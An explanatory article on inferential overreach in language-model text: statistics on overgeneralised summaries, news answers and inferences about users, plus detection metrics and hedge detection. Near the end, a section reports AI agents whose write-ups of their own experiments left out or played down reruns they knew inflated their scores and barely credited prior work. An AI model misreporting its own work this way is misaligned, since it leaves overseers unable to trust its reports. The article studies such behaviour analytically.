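# Detecting unsupported conclusions written as plain fact in model-generated text

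## What is inferential overreach, and why does neutral wording hide it?

Inferential overreach is a claim that goes further than the evidence offered for it. Such a claim can mislead even when every figure beside it is correct. Scientists, journalists and advertisers overreached long before computers wrote prose. Medical researchers have studied the problem more closely than most, because a drug trial report presents the numbers and the conclusion together, so anyone can compare them.

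Large language models now summarise research for people who will never read the original, and they tend to write in an even, factual tone. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) warns that readers may struggle to tell accurate conclusions from overgeneralised ones. An automatic check would help these readers, but its builders first have to decide what it should catch.

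### One trial, two conclusions

In 2002 Osborne and colleagues published a trial of two hormone treatments for advanced breast cancer. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether spin in abstracts misleads language models. Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. The paper reprints the trial's abstract, with the drugs masked as "treatment A" and "comparator B", beside a version from which other researchers had removed the spin.

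The trial randomly assigned 400 postmenopausal women to A or B after their cancer had progressed on earlier hormone treatment. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again. The median was 5.4 months on A and 3.4 months on B, with a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43).

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which patients in two groups get worse at any given moment, so 0.92 means a rate 8% lower on A. The hazard ratio uses each group's whole curve, whereas the gap between the medians, which looks more impressive, compares only one point on each. The confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, here from a rate 26% lower on A to a rate 14% higher. The P value means that if the two treatments worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in about 43 trials out of 100.

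So the women on A did slightly better, and a large disadvantage for A looks unlikely. The figures do not establish that A is better than B or that the two are the same. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an ordinary P value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. To show that two treatments are about equal, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the interval lies within it.

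Osborne and colleagues concluded that "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B". The conclusion in the rewritten abstract is "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B". Both conclusions go beyond what the figures support.

Statisticians call the first kind of claim noninferiority, and it needs a margin. An upper limit of 1.14 is low enough if doctors would accept a rate up to 20% higher on A, but not if they would accept only 10%. The abstract gives no margin. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery*, a 2026 article on how surgeons report such trials, recommends dedicated designs and analyses before anyone claims equivalence or noninferiority.

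The rewritten sentence is harder to fault at first sight because it sounds modest. One way to test it is to convert the interval into a probability, as *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) does for 130 trials with non-significant results. For the breast-cancer trial, the logarithm of 0.92 is −0.083, and the standard error, from the width of the interval, is (ln 1.14 − ln 0.74) / 3.92, or about 0.110. The estimate is therefore 0.76 standard errors on A's side of "no difference". For someone with no prior opinion about the ratio, this makes the probability that A is better about 78%. Read literally, the published conclusion states as fact a claim with a probability of about 78%, while the rewritten one does the same for a claim with a probability of about 22%.

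The 78% is a rough figure because it assumes a flat prior and uses only the main outcome. "Not more effective" is also common shorthand for "we did not show that it was more effective", but its literal meaning goes further than the figures support. The figures do support this sentence: the trial did not show that A delays progression longer than B, and it left room for a modest difference in either direction. The rewriters also changed the evidence, adding results for time to treatment failure and for deaths, and dropping a set of response rates that leaned towards A. The pair is useful for studying overreach, but its "clean" half is not a gold standard.

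### The evidence, the claim and the wording

Inferential overreach involves evidence, a claim, and wording. The evidence is the set of figures or observations, and the claim is what a reader comes away believing. The wording may or may not show how the writer got from the evidence to the claim.

In the abstract, "median TTP was 5.4 months with treatment A" reports a measurement of time to progression (TTP). "Treatment A was at least as effective" is a conclusion drawn from several outcomes and an unstated judgment about how much worse a result could be and still count as "as effective". Both are past-tense statements about treatment A, with no "we infer" or "probably". This is neutral register, wording that states something without marking it as the writer's inference. The abstract does mark its last lines with the heading "Conclusion", but a chatbot that rewrites it as one paragraph can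 drop that heading.

Neutral wording hides overreach because it leaves out the phrases that prompt readers to check a claim. "This must mean" or "we believe" shows that a claim is an inference, so a reader can ask whether the reasoning is sound. There is a little evidence that such cues are less common where readers most need them. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project to measure exaggeration in scientific papers, scored claims for how far they overstate their evidence and then looked at their wording. Most claims used confident language. The more overstated ones used more words like "will", "guaranteed" and "completely", and slightly fewer verbs like "show" and "demonstrate", which at least point back to a study. This is only a hint about prose in general, since the decline was small and the project didn't measure chatbot text.

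In the 1940s, the semanticist S. I. Hayakawa divided statements into reports, inferences and judgments in his textbook *Language In Thought And Action*. A report is something others can verify, and it leaves out inferences and judgments as far as possible. An inference is "a statement about the unknown made on the basis of the known". A judgment expresses the writer's approval or disapproval. "Jack lied to us" contains an inference that Jack knew the truth and a judgment against him for hiding it, although it looks like a report. Hayakawa replaces it with the report that Jack said he did not have his car keys, and that a few minutes later they fell out of his pocket.

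Hayakawa accepted inferences but asked that people know when they are making them. Geology and nuclear physics consist mostly of inferences, and a good mechanic can judge the inside of an engine with surprising accuracy by listening to it. Inferences can be hard to notice because they may take up only part of a sentence. In an essay for the journal *ETC.*, Hayakawa describes a student who telephoned about a newspaper story in which "Communist-led guerrillas" had captured a village. The student had realised that the story reported the capture but inferred that the guerrillas were "Communist-led", an adjective few readers would stop to question.

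Reports and inferences can be hard to separate. Any medical journal would treat a hazard ratio of 0.92 as a report, but it comes from a statistical model with its own assumptions. For detecting overreach, whether a sentence is an inference matters less than whether the evidence supports it and whether the wording marks it as an inference. A sentence can meet one of these conditions without the other. A mechanic who says "your connecting rod is loose" is stating an inference as fact, but the evidence may well support it. An amateur who says "I wonder if it's the connecting rod" may be guessing badly, but does little harm because the guess is marked as one. The dangerous case is when an amateur states a poor guess as flatly as the mechanic states a diagnosis.

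### The main forms

| Form | Evidence | Overreaching claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sample to population | Tumours shrank in 17.5% of 400 postmenopausal women with advanced cancer. | The drug shrinks tumours in about one in six people with breast cancer. |
| Correlation to cause | A student slept badly in a week with two deadlines. | Deadline stress cut the student's sleep. |
| Uncertain to certain | Early results suggest that the drug may delay progression. | The drug delays progression. |
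| Finding to recommendation | The new tablet lowered blood pressure slightly more than the old one. | Doctors should move patients to the new tablet. |
| Behaviour to motive | He pounded the table, swore, and threw a telephone directory at his stenographer. | He was angry. |
| No evidence of an effect to evidence of no effect | A test of partial rewarding in animal training gave a non-significant result. | Partial rewarding does not improve training. |

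The example of the angry man comes from Hayakawa, who admits that the inference seems fairly safe. It belongs in the table because the same kind of inference is sometimes not safe at all, as when a writer says "he was scared of girls" about a man who danced at a party only when a girl asked him.

The claim in the last row deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it sounds cautious. A detector that looks only for enthusiastic wording will miss claims like it. The example comes from *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, which collected 63 statements from abstracts that interpreted non-significant results. Of these, 18 claimed without qualification that there was no effect, and the other 45 carried a caveat or were ambiguous. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a worse case from medicine,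 in which a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins enrolled 100 patients although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. They called the treatments equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. Mistakes like this can lead to deaths. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack were statistically significant on their own, and doctors were slow to recognise the benefit, which was a 22% reduction in deaths when the trials were combined.

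One sentence can overreach in several ways at once. "Deadline stress cut the student's sleep" infers a cause from a coincidence and a state of mind from a phone's record of sleep. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied similar sentences in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They gave language models records of college students' sleep, activity and mood and asked for an explanation of an unusual day. They use the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that implies more than the records can justify, and they check for it with sixteen yes-or-no questions. Some match rows of the table, such as whether the explanation treats an association as a cause, overstates its certainty, or infers a psychological state. Another is whether the model treats a gap in the data as a sign that nothing happened, an error related to the one in the table's last row. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data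 Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), a study of errors in scientific text from language models, sorts overclaims by scope, exclusivity and certainty. Exclusivity is a useful addition because "only this drug works" claims more than "this drug works".

### What overreach is not

Overreach differs from an invented fact. If a summary of the breast-cancer trial had put the number of patients at 600, that would be a fabrication, and a reader could catch it by looking for the number. The phrase "at least as effective" adds no number or event to look for. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an explanation can overreach without saying anything obviously false. Their questions blur the distinction a little, because four of the sixteen concern timing, and an explanation that puts events in the wrong order contains a factual error.

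Overreach is also different from repeating a source's error. If a misprint in the source had changed 400 patients to 4,000, a summary that repeated 4,000 would be false but supported by its source. An overreaching claim, on the other hand, can turn out to be true. A larger trial might later show that A beats B, but the smaller trial would still not have shown it.

An openly stated opinion isn't inferential overreach either. When someone says "I would try A first", the listener can tell that this is the speaker's preference. Without the "I", the same thought becomes "A is the preferred first choice", which reads like a finding.

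*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* also distinguishes claims that nobody can verify, which it treats as worth checking in principle, from overclaims, which it treats as usually not worth checking because they overclaim. This distinction is less convincing. It may suit puffery such as "a revolutionary approach", but not the breast-cancer abstract, since anyone can compare that abstract's conclusion with the interval a few lines above it. The paper notes that overclaiming has no dedicated metric and uses measures of certainty as a proxy.

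### Two yardsticks

Anyone checking a sentence for overreach has to choose whether to compare it with the source text, meaning the article or abstract being summarised, or with the underlying data, such as the hazard ratio, the interval and the number of patients. Both comparisons give the same result when the source does not go beyond its own data, so it is easy to forget that they are different.

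*Fulvestrant is an effective and well-tolerated endocrine therapy for postmenopausal women* (Vergote and Robertson, 2004) discusses the breast-cancer trial under its real names, with fulvestrant as treatment A and anastrozole as comparator B. It combines the trial with a twin trial, for a total of 851 patients and a hazard ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.10. The combined result supports "at least as effective" better than either trial did alone. By the paper's final sentence, however, the claim has become "equal efficacy", which an interval from 18% lower to 10% higher does not establish.

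Fifteen years later, the review *Fulvestrant in the treatment of hormone receptor‐positive/human epidermal growth factor receptor 2‐negative advanced breast cancer* stated as plain fact that "fulvestrant was as effective as anastrozole". This matches the source almost perfectly, since Osborne and colleagues wrote nearly the same words, but it claims more than the data support. The data do support a more careful summary, such as "the trial did not settle which drug is better", yet a checker that compares this summary with the published conclusion would mark it as a departure from the source.

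The 2019 review also states that early studies demonstrated that fulvestrant is noninferior to tamoxifen, an older drug, and this statement does badly on both. The trial it then describes had 587 patients and a hazard ratio of 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.44, which leans against fulvestrant. Vergote and Robertson report that this trial could not demonstrate noninferiority in its overall population.

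Most automatic checkers use the source text because it is available. The data are often missing, and interpreting them takes statistical skill. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these statistics are widespread, even among people with advanced training. A team that wants to label sentences against the data therefore can't assume that scientists' labels will be correct.

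Researchers on language models distinguish faithfulness, which is a generated text's agreement with its source, right or wrong, from factuality, which is its agreement with the world. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing error detectors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of it that says "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts these definitions but notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the categories still overlapped. A third question is whether a particular body of data supports a claim. A claim can lack that support and still be faithful to its source, true, or both.

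### Terms and statistics for judging a detector

A text entails a claim when the claim follows from the text. The sentence "the trial enrolled 400 patients" entails that the trial enrolled more than 300, contradicts "the trial enrolled 200 patients", and leaves open whether the drug worked. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates which of these three relations holds between a text and a claim. Most overreaching claims belong to the third category, where the text leaves the claim open, but so does every harmless remark that the text doesn't mention.

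A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment, such as "may" or "suggests". A generic is a present-tense generalisation with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". This example leaves out which statins, in whom and how often, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Readers can also apply it to far more people than any trial enrolled.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences, 100 overreach. A detector flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 sound sentences.

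- **Sensitivity** is the share of overreaching sentences that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound sentences that it leaves alone: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two: 85%.
- **Kappa** measures agreement beyond chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement that chance would produce, it is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). Here the detector and the true labels agree on 89% of sentences and would agree on 76.4% by chance, so kappa is about 0.53.

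Plain accuracy is a poor guide when overreach is rare. A detector that never flags anything would be right about 900 of the 1,000 sentences. Its accuracy would be 90%, one point higher than the working detector's, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its kappa zero. Some of the models that Yun and colleagues tested for spotting spin behaved this way. They gave every abstract the same label and scored close to 50% on a set in which half the abstracts had spin. The working detector also raises many false alarms, 90 out of 170 flags, which none of the four figures makes obvious.

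Kappa also matters for human readers, because they supply the labels. Two of Zhu's co-authors read the same 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. If each reader found overreach in half the explanations, kappa would be 0.5. If each found it in 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance alone, and the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.22.

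## How often do language models overreach when they report on evidence?

Published rates of overreach range from zero to 73%, and much of that spread arises because researchers counted different things. Most of the detailed evidence concerns summaries of scientific papers, which readers can compare with the originals.

### Summaries of research papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They picked four in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. Some models also summarised 100 full-length medical articles.

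Two coders then read the conclusions in every source and every summary. They called a text "generalised" if its conclusions contained a generic, a result in the present tense, or a recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A third reader, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so people can apply the scheme consistently.

The most common change was from a specific finding to a generic claim. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the duration and the placebo comparison. Recommendations were much rarer. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised the 200 abstracts after a plain request,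 it introduced generic claims in 51 cases, the present tense in 41 and recommendations in only five.

Abstracts generalise too, so the study's main measure subtracts their share:

overgeneralisation = share of summaries with a generalised conclusion − share of originals with one

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. ChatGPT-4o was instructed to avoid inaccuracies when summarising them, and 80 of its 100 summaries had a generalised conclusion. The score is therefore 60 percentage points (80% − 20%). ChatGPT-4o broadened 61 restricted conclusions and narrowed one generalised conclusion.

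Because the score is a net figure, errors in opposite directions cancel. Claude 2 broadened ten conclusions and narrowed thirteen across 200 abstracts, but the number of generalised conclusions only fell from 108 in the abstracts to 105 in its summaries. The score also has a ceiling. Of the 100 science-journal abstracts, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, which left little room for any model to add more, so the medical abstracts are the more informative half.

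The table gives the number of medical summaries, out of 100, with a generalised conclusion. The number for the original abstracts is 20. Peters and Chin-Yee tested some models with only one prompt.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
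| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The models differ greatly. The paper concludes that newer models tended to do worse, and the table mostly supports this, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the clear exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the cause is how companies train chatbots to be helpful, since people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this.

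The paper also reports that Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, and it recommends them for summarising. This is reasonable for Claude 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, doubled the share of generalised texts from 20% to 40% (P = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5's share was only one percentage point higher, at 41% (P = 0.047), yet the paper lists it among the models that reliably broadened conclusions, even though the study had set a threshold of 0.025 for that analysis. Altman and Bland warned against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, so the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not show that it avoids overgeneralising.

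For the full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had already written of the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of generalising were higher for the models than for the experts, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If experts generalised in 20% of summaries, for instance, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, or a little under three times as many.

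The 4.85 also pools models with very different results. The study's coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison included no Claude models, the family that stayed closest to the originals elsewhere.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also mattered. At temperature 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Lowering the temperature is simple, but many chat applications don't let users do it.

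Asking for accuracy seems to have made things worse. Across the study, a prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 46 generalised summaries to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant. The instruction doesn't mention scope or tense, which might explain a lack of improvement, but the increase is harder to explain. The finding also comes from only one wording of the instruction.

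### Whether a broader conclusion is an unsupported one

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a Substack essay, Grawitch accepts the study's counts but disputes what they mean, because the study detects departures from a source's wording without establishing which of them the evidence would support. Grawitch argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are about the most cautious prose scientists write, that the discussion sections of the same papers routinely go further than the summaries did, and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. On this view, part of what the study calls bias is a difference in genre between abstracts and summaries.

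Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge in their introduction that generics and present-tense claims can be warranted, and that they did not assess whether any particular conclusion was. They argue that a claim broader than the source's is still a fault in a summary, even if it is justified, because someone who asks only for a summary wants the source's claims.

That defence works for faithfulness. The *Journal Watch* summaries strengthen it, since they show that a summary can be useful without broadening anything, although Grawitch would answer that experts writing for clinicians are unusually careful. The objection still holds for warrant, as the paper's own examples show. An abstract reported that viral shedding "was frequent" after a first herpes infection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "is common". The scheme counts this as an overgeneralisation, but few doctors would mind. Another abstract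 reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This was flagged because the tense changed. Turning a correlation into a cause is the more serious error, but the scheme has no category for it, so a past-tense version about the women in the study could have passed.

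The true rate of inferential overreach could therefore be higher or lower than these scores. They include harmless changes of tense but miss causal claims in the past tense. They also miss every case in which the model faithfully copied overreach from the abstract, as can happen when a plain-language summary repeats an abstract's spin.

The models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have formally repeated it on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on one document, the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and results from one article can't refute those from 4,900 summaries, but they are a reason not to quote the 2025 percentages as if they described current systems.

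### Generics as a possible cause

Models may broaden findings partly because they rate generic claims highly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people (192 laypeople and 240 with graduate or professional degrees) to rate 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, a past-tense statement, and a hedged statement with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each claim applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and collected 50 sets of responses from each.

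Compared with laypeople, experts interpreted the generics more narrowly and the models interpreted them more broadly. Psychologists' ratings of how widely a generic applied were 0.32 points below laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 below, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 above and DeepSeek's 0.53 above. The gap was larger for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated more than a full point higher than laypeople did.

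The final question was how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52% of the time. In one response it wrote that hedging "can dilute the message". If that preference also operates when the model summarises, it would produce the same shift that Peters and Chin-Yee counted.

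DeepSeek is a problem for this explanation. It gave generics the broadest reading of any group, yet it chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, much as people did. But an earlier version of DeepSeek was among the models that overgeneralised most in the summary study. A model's stated preferences may not match how it writes summaries. Peters and colleagues treat the ratings as evidence of associations the models learned in training, which narrows the possible explanations without settling on one. Fifty runs of one model are also not much like fifty people, since they all come from the same system.

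Generics are common in other model-written prose too. Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, scored 61,600 texts, mostly argumentative essays. A classifier assigns each clause one of 17 types, which are weighted 1 if clearly generic, 0.5 if partly generic and 0 otherwise. A text's score is the average weight of its clauses. For example, an essay with five clearly generic clauses, two partly generic ones and three specific ones would score (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6.

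Scores for essays by American school students clustered around 0.5 to 0.6, and scores for model essays on the same prompts around 0.7 to 0.8. Essays by adult writers from the magazine *Aeon* also peaked at 0.5 to 0.6, so the students' age probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Six human raters agreed only moderately with the automatic ranking (a rank correlation of 0.41), though their picks for the twenty most generic texts overlapped 80% with the metric's.

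An essay on community service isn't based on a trial, so a high score doesn't mean that the essay overreached. The study is more relevant to neutral register. Some models, including ChatGPT, linked generics as if each merely added detail to the last, and Fomsgaard and colleagues suggest that this can "camouflage" an argument as information. In their example, the passage moves from the claim that community service requires communication and leadership skills to the claim that these skills could give students opportunities, and then to what those opportunities would allow.

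### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. It is useful here because the graders were journalists, who have a professional interest in the line between report and opinion. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 common news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025.

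Two of the grading criteria cover problems close to inferential overreach. One was whether an answer made clear "what is someone's opinion and what is fact". The other was editorialisation, which meant adding words that were not in the cited source and that implied a point of view or a value judgement. Gemini failed the opinion criterion when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It stated as fact that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists, but the Wikipedia page it drew on attributed that claim to "some media outlets".

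The study's main finding is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. This figure, which news reports about AI often repeat, is not a rate of overreach. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes missing and wrong links, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Significant problems with opinion or with editorialisation can each have affected at most about 14% of answers, because the other three were the largest causes.

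The results by question are more suggestive. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU links the harder questions partly to the need to separate fact from opinion, although answers about fast-moving stories such as the Myanmar earthquake were just as bad for other reasons. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within a few months. The graders worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and broadcasters have a commercial stake in the outcome.

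### Claims about users

For a chatbot with a memory, the evidence is what its user has told it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job, a hobby and something that happened that morning. The models then performed six tasks for each person, including suggesting a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's apartment.

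This produced 143,616 claims about the invented users. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted them into four classes. A grounded claim restates a given fact, and a reasonable one takes a single common-sense step from it. A stereotyped claim relies on what people in that job or group are supposedly like, and a fabricated one has no basis at all. The last two classes count as over-inference. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-inference rate of the twelve models, at 35.1% (11.3% stereotyped and 23.8% fabricated). GPT-5.5 had a rate of 38.5%, and the small model Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 48.7%. A single human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference (kappa 0.90, which is strong agreement).

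The tasks behind these rates invite invention. In one, models had to describe an apartment knowing only its owner's job, hobby and cat, and 57.8% of their claims counted as over-inference. The figure was 27.0% for the birthday gift task, where a model could build on a stated hobby. Letters of recommendation had the most outright fabrication, because they call for achievements and the models had been given none. The claims were also classified by their evidence, regardless of wording. For example, Sun and colleagues count "as a software engineer, your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as stereotyping, even though "probably" marks it as a guess. Separating marked guesses from flat assertions would give a better indication of how many users the models mislead.

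The models did far better when the researchers asked them directly to list what they could infer about a user and link each inference to evidence. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. The paper describes the gap as a form of "behavioral dishonesty", which goes too far, because a writer asked for a glowing letter rather than for inferences could produce it without believing it. The comparison suggests that much of the overreach comes from the task, since the same models mostly stay within the evidence when asked for inferences.

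Having models check their own answers was of limited help. Each model classified the claims in its own responses. Qwen3-8B reported over-inference in 13.0% of its claims, while the judge found it in 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%. Across the twelve models, those with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher rates according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60, but the confidence interval of −0.90 to +0.06 includes zero. Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For nine of the twelve models, a response with above-median over-inference had a better than 75% chance of getting a higher self-reported rate than a response below the median.

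Unsupported inferences do more harm if a system stores them. In a small pilot with two invented users, models updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. One attribute, "urban professional lifestyle", stayed in the profile even after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The models were instructed to keep earlier attributes, so the growth is unsurprising. The contradiction is more worrying, because a later reader of the profile couldn't tell that "urban professional" had started as a guess. Models that summarize conversations can make a similar error, turning an indirect cue into something that no speaker said.

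### Models that could have checked

In all these studies, someone has to judge what the evidence supports. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, avoids this problem by using artificial puzzles whose answers a program can work out. In one type, a model is given a table of five candidates and must name the one who qualifies, but only if exactly one does. A candidate qualifies if every field is "yes". One candidate clearly qualifies, and another has a missing field. The first candidate is the right answer if the missing value is "no", but if it is "yes", two candidates qualify and the right answer is "not established".

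The model had a tool that could look up the missing value, and its instructions said that missing meant unknown and that it must not make assumptions. The program tries each possible value and checks whether the right answer changes. If it does, a model that names the first candidate without finding out the value has gone beyond its evidence, whatever the value turns out to be.

Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported answer in 33 of 512 responses (6.4%). In one recorded case, it reasoned that the missing field could change the result, but then treated the unknown value as a no. Gemma 4 31B looked up the value all 512 times and never gave an unsupported answer. Qwen's error was partly a matter of chance, since 29 of the 31 puzzles that triggered it did so in only one of two runs. In a separate experiment with 64 puzzles, 21 responses (about a third) were unsupported, so neither percentage is a fixed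 rate for the model.

Eleven of those 21 unsupported answers were correct by luck, so a test that scored only accuracy would have passed them. This is a practical reason to assess support separately from truth. The errors were also easy to repair. When Bronder supplied a missing value that ruled out each of the 33 unsupported answers in the main experiment, Qwen withdrew all 33. When the tool sent a reply of the same length with no value in it, Qwen withdrew none. The puzzles are very different from medical abstracts, and their great advantage, that one can compute whether the evidence is sufficient, does not extend to most real text.

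### Models that report on their own research

AI agents increasingly run experiments and write up the results, so they can overreach when they report on evidence they produced themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

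Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. Fable 5 and Sol had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described the models' methods in detail, although those methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. The write-ups from two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra built on a partial version of that method without saying so, and Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

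A handful of write-ups is too few to estimate a rate, and Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The cases matter for detection because they judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue"; the models overreached by leaving information out. Someone who compared the conclusions with the figures printed beside them might find nothing wrong, since the evidence against those conclusions was in the training logs.

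## Can the wording of a claim show that it is too strong?

The easiest way to check whether a claim is too strong is to look only at its wording, not the evidence. Writers show how strongly they are asserting something with words like "may", "is linked to" and "causes", and a program can learn to recognise them. Researchers built such programs years before today's chatbots, mostly for biomedical papers. These programs can measure some kinds of exaggeration across thousands of texts, but only when someone also supplies facts about the studies behind the claims.

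### Finding hedges

In 2010, 23 teams competed to detect hedges. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes the contest's practical aim, which was to keep programs that collect facts from biology papers, such as which proteins interact, from recording guesses as facts. Linguists marked the hedges in thousands of sentences, counting auxiliaries such as "might", verbs such as "suggest", adjectives such as "likely", and even "or". A hedge can also be a whole phrase. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the phrase "raises the question of" expresses doubt only about the cystitis, because the thickening is an observation.

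The contest used a score called F1, which combines precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, with recall, another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with 80 correct flags out of 170 and a sensitivity of 80%, like the hypothetical one described earlier, would score 0.59.

The best system scored 0.86 at picking out hedged sentences in biology papers. On Wikipedia the best score was 0.60, and that system missed almost half of its targets, which were "weasel" phrases such as "some people claim". These phrases vary more than scientists' hedges and are often harmless in context. The best score for identifying exactly which words a hedge applies to was only 0.57, but one misplaced boundary was enough to make an answer wrong.

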